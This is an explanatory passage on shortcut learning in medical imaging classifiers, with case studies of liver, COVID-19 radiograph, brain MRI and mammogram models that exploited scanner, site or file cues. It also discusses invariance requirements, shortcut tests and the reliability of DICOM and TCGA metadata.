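Pritha and colleagues found a shortcut in their own liver study. One of their classifiers was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that used measurements of the liver's shape and texture. They first tested it by cross-validation, splitting the patients into five groups and testing on each in turn. The training data included all three scanners every time. The classifier's AUC for cirrhosis was 0.726 on one scanner, but fell to 0.171 on that scanner when they trained it only on the other two.

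A score so far below 0.5 suggests that the classifier had learned a rule whose meaning had reversed. An unfamiliar scanner can make a classifier's ranking no better than guessing, but it would not normally reverse the ranking.

The team traced the rule to their own software. For some image orientations, the program that cropped the scan to the liver had missed the liver completely. In 115 of 460 examinations, this error set 189 of the 198 measurements to zero. On the two training scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients (80%) had cirrhosis, compared with 52% of all patients there. The forest could therefore learn that zeros meant cirrhosis, but none of the 22 affected patients on the third scanner had it.

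Correcting the program barely changed the measurements of the other 345 patients, so the before-and-after comparison mostly shows the effect of the error. The cross-validated AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.568, and the AUC with the scanner left out rose from 0.171 to 0.519, so the forest had never been much use for identifying cirrhosis on this scanner.

Cross-validation would probably have missed other, similar errors. Pritha and colleagues planted artificial errors in the data in 24 ways. A ranking score similar to the AUC changed by at most 0.013 under cross-validation, but fell by as much as 0.090 when they left out the affected scanner.

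Routine image processing can also leave a cue that classifiers use. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained a network on differently processed versions of 990 brain scans and traced a shortcut to the software step that removes everything except the brain.

### COVID-19 radiographs from separate sources

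In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. Images of the new disease were scarce, and often all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from another. In the formula, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, so recognising the collection gives an AUC of 1. Researchers can't build a matched test set from these images, because the first collection has no healthy patients.

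Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington investigated these detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to the university's Allen School (2021), they trained networks on a dataset that replicated the published approach, then tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on images from other hospital systems. The networks did well on the first test, but their accuracy halved on the second. The team then trained networks on the second dataset, which came from a single region and should have had fewer misleading cues. Those networks also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

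To find the cues, the team drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left or right marker, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team then swapped the written text between a positive and a negative radiograph, and found that the networks' performance depended on it. They also trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and the reverse, and the detectors usually misclassified these altered images. Changing the detector's design made little difference across hundreds of trained versions, but changing the data made a large difference.

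At least one of the faulty detectors, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because hospitals relied on laboratory tests to diagnose COVID-19.

### Brain scans: a readable site and a suspicious score

The evidence from brain imaging is more circumstantial. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues trained a network on 1,880 brain scans from 41 centres and 19 scanner models. It distinguished Parkinson's patients from healthy people with 74% accuracy. They then froze the network and trained a new final layer on its features to identify where each scan came from. This version identified the scanner model 79% of the time and the centre 71% of the time.

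This is a probe, so it doesn't show that the network used the centre to make its predictions. The centre can also be predicted from the raw scans, as *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* found across 41 sites. The probe also predicted sex with 75% accuracy, not far above the 65% that always answering "male" would achieve. But the disease was about equally common in men and women in these data, so knowing a patient's sex could not have helped the network, whether or not its features revealed it.

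Souza and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides an association into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through a third variable. They measured how much of the link between a patient's true and predicted diagnosis ran through the centre that the probe predicted. For the centre, the indirect part (1.499) was about as large as the direct part (1.490). For the scanner model, the indirect part was smaller, at 0.728 compared with 2.003 for the direct part.

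These figures are consistent with a shortcut but do not prove one. The probe and the disease classifier use the same features. If some centres scanned mostly Parkinson's patients, the probe could use real signs of the disease to guess the centre, and a classifier that relied only on those signs would show part of the same pattern. A shortcut was available, however, because one contributing collection, OASIS, had only healthy people.

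Matthias Wilms, one of the paper's senior authors, described an external test in a talk. According to MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, clinicians said they trusted the system after seeing that its saliency maps highlighted regions known to matter in Parkinson's disease. The team then held one centre back from training, and accuracy on that centre dropped suddenly.

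Studies of ADHD and autism have produced similar warnings. *Digital pathology of the living brain* reports an ADHD classifier that was right for 98.7% of patients when the same scanner sites appeared in training and validation, but for 78.4% when each site in turn was left out of training and used for validation. The 98.7% is suspicious because the paper puts clinicians' agreement on the diagnosis at only 70 to 80%. The paper goes too far in attributing the whole gap of 20.3 percentage points to site signals, because unfamiliar scanners and different patients can lower accuracy even when a classifier uses no shortcut.

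*A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* reports that a baseline using only the site was 66.0% accurate for ADHD, almost as accurate as the classifier trained on MRI data (67.4%). For autism, the site-only baseline was 55.0% accurate and the MRI classifier was 64.3% accurate. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* reports 64.6% accuracy for predicting autism from the site alone. This is close to the first paper's MRI result for autism, though the two studies may not have used the same participants.

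Sometimes the diagnosis can be predicted from the image file without knowing the site. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) examined six public collections of mammograms. In one Saudi collection, image width and height separated suspicious from normal breasts with an AUC of 1.0 in one copy of the data and 0.979 in another. Developers usually resize images before training, which hides the original dimensions, but simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847 after resizing. In part of a Chinese collection, the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.993. A network isn't given that number, so it could use this pattern only if something visible in the images changed with the number. Toufah and colleagues did not train any diagnostic networks, so their results show which collections offer a shortcut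 but not which classifiers have used one.

### How the tests compare

A matched test most directly measures a classifier's performance on real patients, because it uses unaltered images and prevents a known cue from improving the score. It requires good metadata and enough healthy patients scanned on each machine, and it can control only for recorded variables. Badgeley's classifier would have passed if the team had matched the radiographs only on age and sex, as other researchers had done.

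An external test can reveal a problem without a list of suspected cues. A drop in the score is hard to interpret because the new hospital may differ in its patients, labels and image quality at the same time. A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since some cues, such as the word "PORTABLE" on a radiograph, can work at both hospitals. The clearest external results are reversals like the liver study's 0.171.

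Swapping the cue keeps the patient constant, so any consistent change in the score comes from the edit. Text markers are simple to edit, but changing a cue that affects the whole picture requires generating a new image, and the generator may also alter the anatomy. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers made beam direction correlate with fluid around the lungs at ten strengths and trained a classifier on each version of the data. They then compared each classifier's scores for the original radiographs with its scores for copies generated as if the beam had come from the other side. As a control, they also scored copies that they had only flipped, shifted slightly or recoloured. The paired scores revealed shortcuts that did not show up in the classifiers' accuracy.

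Saliency maps are the weakest evidence when someone inspects them one image at a time. A bright patch over a text marker can point to a shortcut, but a scanner's signature also extends across the tissue, so a map that highlights the brain looks the same whether the network is using anatomy or noise. In the Parkinson's study, clinicians approved the maps before testing on a held-out centre revealed a problem. Bender and colleagues learned more from their maps because they averaged them over a whole test set, compared them with those of a network trained on balanced data, and knew from the hardware where the noise should appear. As the link between scanner and label grew stronger, the highlighted area moved above the skin, where there is no tissue, and finally to an arc that matched one machine's noise pattern.

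Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They divide every image into regions, rank the regions by their importance to the suspect network, and combine the rankings over the whole test set. They do the same for a network trained on balanced data and another trained to predict the suspected cue. If the suspect network's ranking is more similar to the cue predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the suspect network has probably learned the shortcut. They tested the method with patients' sex as the cue, in chest radiographs and brain scans. It should also work for scanners wherever developers can assemble a balanced training set, which the early COVID-19 collections could not have supplied.

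## What should be the same across hospitals?

A classifier that relies on the hospital or scanner may score the same lung differently on two machines. Developers who want to prevent this ask for *invariance*, meaning that something about the network should stay the same across hospitals. Papers use the word for at least three different requirements. When hospitals have different disease rates, a useful network generally can't meet more than one of them.

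### Three meanings of invariance

*Site independence* requires the features to have the same distribution at every hospital:

Φ(X) ⊥ S

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". If an image's features are independent of the hospital, they can't be used to tell which hospital produced the image, and any classifier that uses only those features flags the same share of patients at every hospital. Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues start from this independence requirement in *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization* (2019). To predict what a brain scan would have looked like on a different scanner, they train a network to encode each scan in numbers that hold as little information as possible about the original scanner.

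*Independence within diagnosis* compares diseased patients only with diseased patients, and healthy with healthy:

Φ(X) ⊥ S | Y

The bar means "given". Hospitals may differ in how many patients have pneumonia, but the distribution of features should be the same everywhere among patients with pneumonia, and the same everywhere among patients without it. At any fixed threshold, a classifier then has the same sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and the same specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at every hospital.

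*Equal risk* concerns what the features mean:

P(Y = 1 | Φ(X), S = s) is the same for every site s

Two patients with the same features should have the same chance of disease, whichever hospital they attend. Arjovsky and colleagues express this by requiring a single final layer *w* to be the best possible one at every hospital. The condition applies only to feature values that occur at more than one hospital, which leaves a large loophole. The invented classifier that gave every image from the cancer hospital a score of 0.4 and every image from the community hospital 0.1 satisfies the condition, because neither score occurs at both.

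Much of the theory comes from research on fairness, where the groups differ by sex or race. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive rate parity as the corresponding conditions on a classifier's predictions.

If all hospitals have the same prevalence, independence within diagnosis guarantees the other two conditions, because features and disease then have the same joint distribution everywhere. Site independence alone guarantees much less. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), with an example in which each image is a single number. In hospital terms, the numbers at one hospital run from −1 to 0, and the upper half are diseased. At the other they run from 1 to 2, and the lower half are diseased. A classifier that flags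 everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right. Shifting both sets of numbers to run from 0 to 1 makes the features match perfectly, but it also gives one hospital's diseased patients the same values as the other's healthy ones. Any answer for a given value is then wrong at one of the two hospitals, so any classifier's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1.

### Why unequal disease rates force a choice

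Suppose a classifier's yes-or-no results are independent of the site, so that it flags the same share *q* of patients at two hospitals with prevalences π₁ and π₂. Where *q* is below the prevalence, the classifier must miss at least the difference. Where *q* is above it, at least the difference must be false alarms. The error rate at each hospital is therefore at least the distance between *q* and that hospital's prevalence, and

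error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Zhao and Gordon proved that if a classifier's predictions are independent of the group, its error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' disease rates. Pneumonia rates are 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the two error rates must add up to at least 33%. For example, suppose 1,000 patients from each hospital include 342 with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 12 at NIH. A classifier that flags 100 patients at each hospital misses at least 242 cases at Mount Sinai and raises at least 88 false alarms at NIH, for a total of at least 330 errors. Flagging any other number between 12 and 342 gives the same minimum. At least one hospital must therefore have an error rate of 16.5% or more, however good the images are.

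Partial independence lowers the bound but does not remove it. If the shares of patients flagged at the two hospitals differ by 0.20, the errors must still add up to at least 0.13. Zhao and colleagues prove a version that uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much the features themselves differ. It is looser, and gives only about 0.08 for these two hospitals when the features match completely. They also found the effect in networks that learned to read handwritten digits or house numbers from one collection while matching their features to a second, which contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the second collection rose quickly, then gradually fell as training continued.

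The bound limits yes-or-no decisions but not the ranking of patients within a hospital. A network that recognises the hospital could convert its score for each patient into a percentile within that hospital. Percentiles have the same distribution everywhere, so they satisfy site independence, and they could still rank each hospital's patients perfectly. But doctors would need to know the hospital to interpret a percentile, because a patient at the 80th percentile would have pneumonia at Mount Sinai and not at NIH.

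Independence within diagnosis avoids the bound because it lets a classifier flag more patients where more are ill, but it conflicts with equal risk. For example, if a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 at both hospitals, a flagged patient is more likely to be ill at the hospital where the disease is more common.

| Per 1,000 patients | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 342 | 12 |
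| Correctly flagged | 274 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 132 | 198 |
| Chance of pneumonia if flagged | 68% | 5% |

The classifier recognises pneumonia equally well at both hospitals, but a positive result is usually right at Mount Sinai and usually wrong at NIH. A positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four at either hospital, but the odds before the test are 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. A positive result at NIH would have to multiply the odds by about 171 to make pneumonia as likely as it is after a positive result at Mount Sinai. A stricter threshold is the usual way to get closer to that, but it misses more cases.

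Zhao and Gordon cite Alexandra Chouldechova's theorem that, when prevalence differs between hospitals, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive rate parity. A perfect classifier can satisfy both, but it flags exactly the patients who are ill, so it violates site independence.

Site independence can't be combined with either of the other conditions. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals and each value carries the same risk, averaging the risks gives both hospitals the same prevalence, which contradicts the assumption that prevalence differs. If the features are instead independent of the site both overall and within each diagnosis, hospitals with different proportions of diseased patients must still have the same overall feature distribution. This is possible only if diseased and healthy patients have the same feature distribution,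 which makes the features useless for diagnosis.

### Which requirement fits which difference

The choice depends on why the hospitals differ. Castro and colleagues represent the possible reasons in causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. When a laboratory test has established the diagnosis, the disease *Y* alters the patient's anatomy *A*, and the anatomy shapes the image *X*:

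Y → A → X

When someone assigned the label by looking at the image, the label comes last:

A → X → Y

To tell the two apart, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing could change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, but not a biopsy result. Labels taken from radiology reports, like many of those in the pneumonia study, are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

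In a causal diagram, each difference between hospitals adds an arrow from the site *S* to whatever it changes. Requiring something to be the same across hospitals is appropriate if the anatomy itself would meet that requirement. Otherwise, enforcing it pushes the network to discard or distort information it needs for the diagnosis.

| What differs between hospitals | Diagram | Requirement that fits |
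|---|---|---|
| Only the scanner or protocol | Y → A → X ← S | All three |
| How common the disease is | S → Y → A → X | Independence within diagnosis |
| How the disease shows in the body | Y → A ← S, A → X | None, for the anatomy as a whole |
| The patients, with labels read from the image | S → A → X → Y | Equal risk |
| How people label the same image | A → X → Y ← S | Site independence, but the labels still need repair |

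Moyer and colleagues' test data are close to the pure scanner case. The same 15 people were scanned on two scanners, with two protocols on each, so differences between the sets of scans could not come from having different patients. In this case, making the features independent of the scanner need not remove any information about the patients. The features can still lose detail if one scanner produces sharper images than the other, because they can match only if the network ignores the extra detail.

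Hospitals with different disease rates usually have different scanners too. Independence from hospital within each diagnosis is still the right requirement, because neither difference changes how the disease affects the anatomy. The network's scores then need to be adjusted to each hospital's disease rate.

Castro and colleagues use the term *manifestation shift* for cases where the disease itself looks different, as the more advanced pneumonia on a ward may. They see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about how the appearance differs. When hospitals have different patients but people assign labels from the images by the same criteria, what a model learns at one hospital is valid at the other, provided the training images cover the kinds of patient seen there. Forcing the features to match across hospitals would then be a mistake. If only one of two hospitals treats children,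 for instance, the network would have to discard whatever distinguishes a child's chest from an adult's. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that matching features is too strict a requirement when groups partly overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on one group did better.

What should be the same across hospitals also depends on how each hospital selects its data. Selecting by disease acts like a difference in prevalence. Selecting by image, for example by rejecting noisy scans, leaves the chance of disease for a given image unchanged, so equal risk is a suitable requirement. Selecting by both can link disease to image features that are unrelated to it among patients generally. Suppose a hospital keeps a radiograph only if the patient has pneumonia or a portable machine took the image. Every image from the fixed machine will then come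 from a patient with pneumonia, even if pneumonia has nothing to do with the choice of machine. Correcting for this requires knowing how the hospital selected the images.

### Does the wrong requirement do harm?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study classifiers whose output should stay the same when an irrelevant attribute of the input changes. They prove that when the label causes the input, as a disease causes changes in an image, the output of such a classifier must be independent of that attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

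Their experiments used product reviews. In one, they marked the common words "the" and "a", so that the cue ran through the whole text as a scanner's signature runs through an image. They trained classifiers to predict the reviewer's rating, then switched the mark and counted how many predictions changed. Penalising dependence on the mark within each rating reduced the share that changed to 1.4%. Penalising dependence overall reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty made the classifier much less accurate. In another experiment, on unmarked reviews, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the cue it was meant to ignore.

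Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence requirement is right for every kind of difference between datasets. They tested this on images of toys whose lighting was linked to the type of toy. Accuracy on a new collection was 65.5% with ordinary training, 72.7% when the network's output was made independent of the lighting overall, 79.7% when it was made independent within each type of toy, and 85.4% when it was made independent within each type and each collection. The last step helped because the collections contained different toys. The first two requirements matched the data poorly but still beat ordinary training, though accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers enforced them too strongly.

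These results apply more naturally to scanners than to hospitals. It makes sense to ask how a patient's image would have looked on another scanner, and the difference should not affect the diagnosis. Hospitals also differ in their patients and doctors. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating a label for the source of the data as the irrelevant attribute itself, even where both lead to the same formula.

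A model that meets the right requirement may still give the same patient different scores on different machines. If changing the scanner made two healthy patients swap scores, the distribution of scores for healthy patients would stay the same. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that these independence conditions don't limit how much individual predictions can depend on an attribute such as the scanner.

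### When scanner, patients and labels change together

A site label records that two images came from different hospitals, but not why the images differ. If one hospital has many more positive labels than another, as Mount Sinai did, its patients may be sicker or its labelling looser. If everything else were equal, the images could help distinguish these explanations, since a difference in prevalence alone would leave the positive images looking alike at both hospitals. But if the hospitals also use different scanners, the positive images will look different under either explanation. Jones and Glocker (2025) note in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that, in general, opposing causal accounts can fit the same data equally well, and a method suited to one may be wrong for the other. Separating the causes requires collecting data in which only one of them varies, for instance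 by having the same radiologists relabel images from both hospitals.

Labelling differences between hospitals do more harm when a network can easily tell the hospitals apart. Jones and Glocker trained disease classifiers on 11 combinations of an image collection and a patient trait, such as chest radiographs split by sex. In each, they relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy, then tested on correct labels. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group, since the network could learn a separate rule for it. These groups were not hospitals, but networks usually recognise hospitals at least as easily, so one hospital's labelling errors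 may well reduce accuracy mainly for its own patients.

Removing site information from a network's features can help if future data differ from the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a result about groups that also applies when the groups are hospitals. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, making the features independent of site can't remove information the network would otherwise have used without also losing information useful for the test. Ordinary training uses the site only if it helps to predict the label, and in that case it also helps on an identically distributed test. A correction that would help on different data can therefore look harmful in an internal test. When Jones and colleagues tested on data without the training bias, removing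 group information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group where groups were easy to recognise, but lowered it for both groups where they were not.

Equal risk is a weak safeguard when there are few training sites. A network that relies on the word "PORTABLE" can have equal risk at two hospitals that use portable machines in similar ways, and the fault would appear only at a third that uses them for everyone. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simple mathematical model, that features with site-dependent parts can give equal risk across all training sites and fewer errors there than truly invariant features.

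Arjovsky and colleagues calculated how many environments (here, hospitals) would be enough in a linear model. With *d* input measurements, and features that keep *r* independent combinations of them, the number must exceed d − r + d/r. For 1,024 measurements and 512 combinations, that means more than 514 hospitals. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no corresponding proof for nonlinear networks. The environments must also differ in relevant ways, so randomly splitting one hospital's data adds nothing.

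None of the three requirements can help if all the diseased patients come from one site and all the healthy ones from another, as in many early COVID-19 datasets, because site and disease are then the same variable. Features independent of the site are also independent of the disease, so the bound on the two error rates rises to 1, which is no better than calling every patient healthy. A network that recognises only the site satisfies the other two requirements, because each diagnosis comes from just one site and no feature value occurs at both sites. Veitch and colleagues assume that every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label in order to guarantee good performance under the worst change in the link between attribute and label. For hospitals, this means that each one must supply both diseased and healthy patients.

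## Should an environment be a hospital, a scanner or a protocol?

Whether each environment has both diseased and healthy patients depends on how finely researchers divide their images. A hospital may have plenty of both but rarely use one of its scanners on healthy patients. The usual labels are listed below, roughly from coarse to fine.

| Label | What the images in a group share | What can still differ |
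|---|---|---|
| Dataset | File format, resizing, often the method of labelling | Hospitals, if several contributed |
| Hospital | Local patients, referral habits, reporting doctors | Departments and machines |
| Department | Patients who are about equally ill, a few machines | Settings |
| Manufacturer | A general style of image processing | Models, hospitals, patients |
| Model | Detector and hardware design | Software, settings, wear |
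| Software version | The processing program | Options that users choose |
| Reconstruction kernel or MRI sequence | The recipe for turning signals into a picture | Machines, hospitals, patients |
| Single device | One machine's faults and calibration | Software and settings over the years |
| Date range on one device | The software and habits of that period | Protocols and patients |

A reconstruction kernel is a filter that CT software uses to trade sharpness against noise. An MRI sequence is the programme of radio pulses and timings for a scan.

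Dataset, hospital and department labels describe places, while manufacturer, model and version labels describe equipment, so they do not form a single hierarchy. Kernels and sequences can vary within any of these labels, because one machine may use several in a day. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) used 262 pairs of image series from an American lung-screening trial, each pair from a single CT examination. The two series in a pair therefore share a patient, hospital and scanner, and only a label as fine as the reconstruction can distinguish them.

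### Balanced hospitals, unbalanced scanners

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest radiographs, 200 of which show disease. Both use scanner model P on the wards and model Q in the outpatient clinic.

| Images showing disease | Model P | Model Q | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 180 of 500 (36%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 180 of 500 (36%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

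The hospitals have equal disease rates, so recognising the hospital gives an AUC of 0.5. But scanner model P made 90% of the diseased images and 40% of the healthy ones, so recognising the scanner model gives ½ + (0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.75. A classifier that has learned only to recognise the scanner model scores 0.75 at both hospitals, so training at A and testing at B would not reveal the shortcut. It also meets all three invariance requirements across the hospitals. If the environment is the scanner model, the classifier's AUC within each environment is 0.5, which reveals the shortcut.

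Now suppose hospital B has its scanners the other way round, with model Q on the wards. Each model then has an overall disease rate of 20%, so the imbalance isn't visible from the model label either. It is visible only if each hospital's own machines are labelled separately. This time an external test would detect the fault, because a classifier that learned at A to associate model P with disease would score 0.25 at B.

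Machines of the same model can differ enough for this to matter, as Bender and colleagues' two photoacoustic machines did.

### What finer labels cost

Every further division leaves fewer cases in each group. Badgeley and colleagues' hip radiographs included about 700 with a fracture, or roughly 59 per scanner. Howard and colleagues compared patients only across institutions that had sent at least 20 slides, and seven institutions had sent 50 or more for breast cancer. Coarse labels such as manufacturer can also produce small groups. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* sampled 60 CT pairs from four manufacturers, and only three of the pairs came from Philips.

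Small groups give unstable measurements. At invented hospital A, scanner model Q has produced images of 20 diseased and 480 healthy patients over a year. By a standard approximation, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 could easily score anywhere from 0.68 to 0.92 on them. Dividing the images by month leaves an average of fewer than two diseased patients in each group. If those patients arrive at random, about two months will have none.

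A group without diseased patients has no AUC. In training, it can show how healthy people look on a machine, but not whether disease looks the same on that machine as on others. Forcing its features to match those of a group with both healthy and diseased patients would make some healthy patients look like diseased ones.

The environment label should identify whatever might carry the shortcut and differ at the next hospital. If a developer suspects the processing software, grouping by software version is better than grouping by device because it pools cases from every hospital that runs that version. If the developer suspects differences in patients or labelling, the hospital is the better label, since a scanner's serial number doesn't indicate how radiologists word their reports. A study can keep both labels and use each where it fits.

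### How often the header is wrong

Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, examined headers from two CT and two MRI machines at Aachen University Hospital. Only one of the four machines filled in the field for the body part. Of 580 images, 90 (15.5%) had false entries that put them in the wrong category, and a second check a year later gave 15.3%. The entry came from the examination protocol, and staff often used a protocol meant for something else because it gave a better picture. Even when the entry named the wrong body part, it may well have correctly recorded how the machine made the image, which is what an environment label needs.

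More recent audits have found very uneven error rates. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists checked about 390,000 radiographs from two institutions. They corrected the body-part label in 3.9% of images from one institution and 12.8% from the other. At the first, they also corrected the view label in 3.3% of chest radiographs. At Emory University, *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) found that 1.87% of almost 2.5 million chest images were side views labelled as frontal in the header.

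Blank fields are more common than wrong ones. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used data from 39 centres in seven countries. Only 56.5% of the series descriptions mentioned the view, and 2.9% of those would have led to a side view being labelled as frontal. In *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) processed 151,090 examinations at the University Hospital Erlangen. The body part was missing from 24% of the image series, and even for knees, 46% of series did not record left or right. None of the angiography series (pictures of blood vessels) gave a body part, mainly because of limitations in the system, so a researcher who dropped every series with a blank field would lose all the angiograms.

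These audits focus on body part and view, which a radiologist can confirm by looking at the image. A wrong software version or serial number would be much harder to spot. Hospitals also strip headers to protect patients before sharing images, and *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* warns that this can remove metadata needed for later processing.

Even modest error rates in the recorded scanner model can make a correction fail. Suppose that 12.8% of images from the first pair of invented hospitals, chosen at random, carry the wrong model. A developer weights the images so that each recorded model has a disease rate of 20%. Of the 81 diseased images recorded under model Q, 46 come from model P, and the weighting multiplies the influence of all 81 by about 2.5. After weighting, the disease rates by true model are about 30% for P and 9% for Q, so predicting disease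 from the true model alone still gives an AUC of 0.66. With errors in 3.9% of images, the AUC is 0.57.

### Changes under an unchanged label

A label can be correct and still miss a change in the images. The software upgrade that quadrupled a breast-screening AI's recalls changed neither the hospital nor the machine. Li and colleagues estimated that software had boosted the local contrast of 397,384 chest radiographs, 16% of their collection, and found that the headers did not distinguish these images from the rest. To identify them, they searched each examination for nearly identical pairs and took the noisier image to be the processed one, assuming that the processing adds noise.

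Dates can help locate such changes. Källman (2011) used stored header data to track the exposure index, which reflects how much radiation reached the detector. The analysis found 281 shifts that needed investigation, most of them abrupt. An automated method caught 87% of the abrupt shifts that people had identified by eye, with a specificity of 99.7%. A researcher could start a new environment at each shift instead of dividing a machine's history into arbitrary months. But the exposure index would probably miss an upgrade that changes only image processing, because the amount of radiation stays the same.

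### What a TCGA site code records

Studies of The Cancer Genome Atlas usually take the site from the barcode on each sample. According to the GDC's official guide, *TCGA Barcode*, the "02" in TCGA-02-0001 is the tissue source site and stands for brain tumour samples from MD Anderson, a cancer hospital. Because the code identifies both the cancer and the supplier, a hospital that sent several kinds of tumour may have several codes.

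The supplier isn't always a hospital. Seven Bridges' *TCGA GRCh38 metadata* defines a tissue source site as a clinical site that collects and provides samples, but a contract record reproduced by Grantome includes companies with tissue banks. The breast cancer slides that Howard and colleagues studied came partly from the International Genomics Consortium and a supplier called ILSBio. One site code could therefore cover tissue from several hospitals.

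The code doesn't establish where the slides were stained or scanned. Source sites sent their tissue to a central laboratory, which TCGA's *Biospecimen Core Resource* places at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio. The hospital's *Tissue Source Site (TSS) Shipment Checklist* instructed sites to prepare and stain frozen "top-slides" before shipping, and to make digital images "if applicable", so some scanning may have happened elsewhere. The checklist gives no such instruction for slides of tissue in paraffin. A slide's barcode adds only whether the section came from the top, middle or bottom of the sample.

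Later users give different accounts of the scanners. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* lists both Aperio and Hamamatsu machines and two resolutions for the prostate slides, whereas *GICPIdb* names a single Aperio model for its slides of digestive cancers. Both could be right, since they cover different cancers. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* used lung, prostate and bladder slides without information on which scanners had made them or how the samples had been prepared. The site code is a sensible label for keeping one supplier's tissue together, but a poor one for studying the effect of a scanner.

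### A setting as both cue and remedy

Labels for the protocol also matter for fairness between groups of patients. Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest radiograph, and differences in body build do not explain this ability. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while networks given the images reached AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar build.

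William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that acquisition settings influence a model's ability to recognize race in chest X-rays, and that countering their effect reduces underdiagnosis bias (cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, 2026). *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. The bias is that this happens more often in some groups than in others.

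The direction of the X-ray beam can be both a clue to a patient's race and a means of correcting a classifier's unequal error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70% of diseased patients in one racial group and 40% in another have bedside images, taken with the beam from the front, so the view gives a hint of race. With a single threshold, a classifier catches 90% of disease in bedside images and 60% in standing ones. It then misses 19% of the disease in the first group and 28% in the second, although it never uses race. If each view instead has its own threshold, set so that the classifier catches 80% of disease in that view, it misses 20% in both groups. This correction requires knowing the view but not the patient's race. A hospital label could not replace the view label, because most hospitals make both kinds of image.

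Settings can also change how visible a disease is, and a different threshold cannot reveal a tumour that a setting hides. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports a separate study by Lotter's team in which settings affected the performance of both radiologists and AI.

### Working out the groups from images or headers

When the header is blank or unreliable, researchers can infer the label. For simple attributes, the image can be a better guide than the header. Mitsuyama and colleagues' network classified the body part correctly in 98.5% of images from the second institution, whereas radiologists reviewing the header labels there left 87.2% unchanged. The network was trained on corrected labels from the first institution, so people still had to check those labels once.

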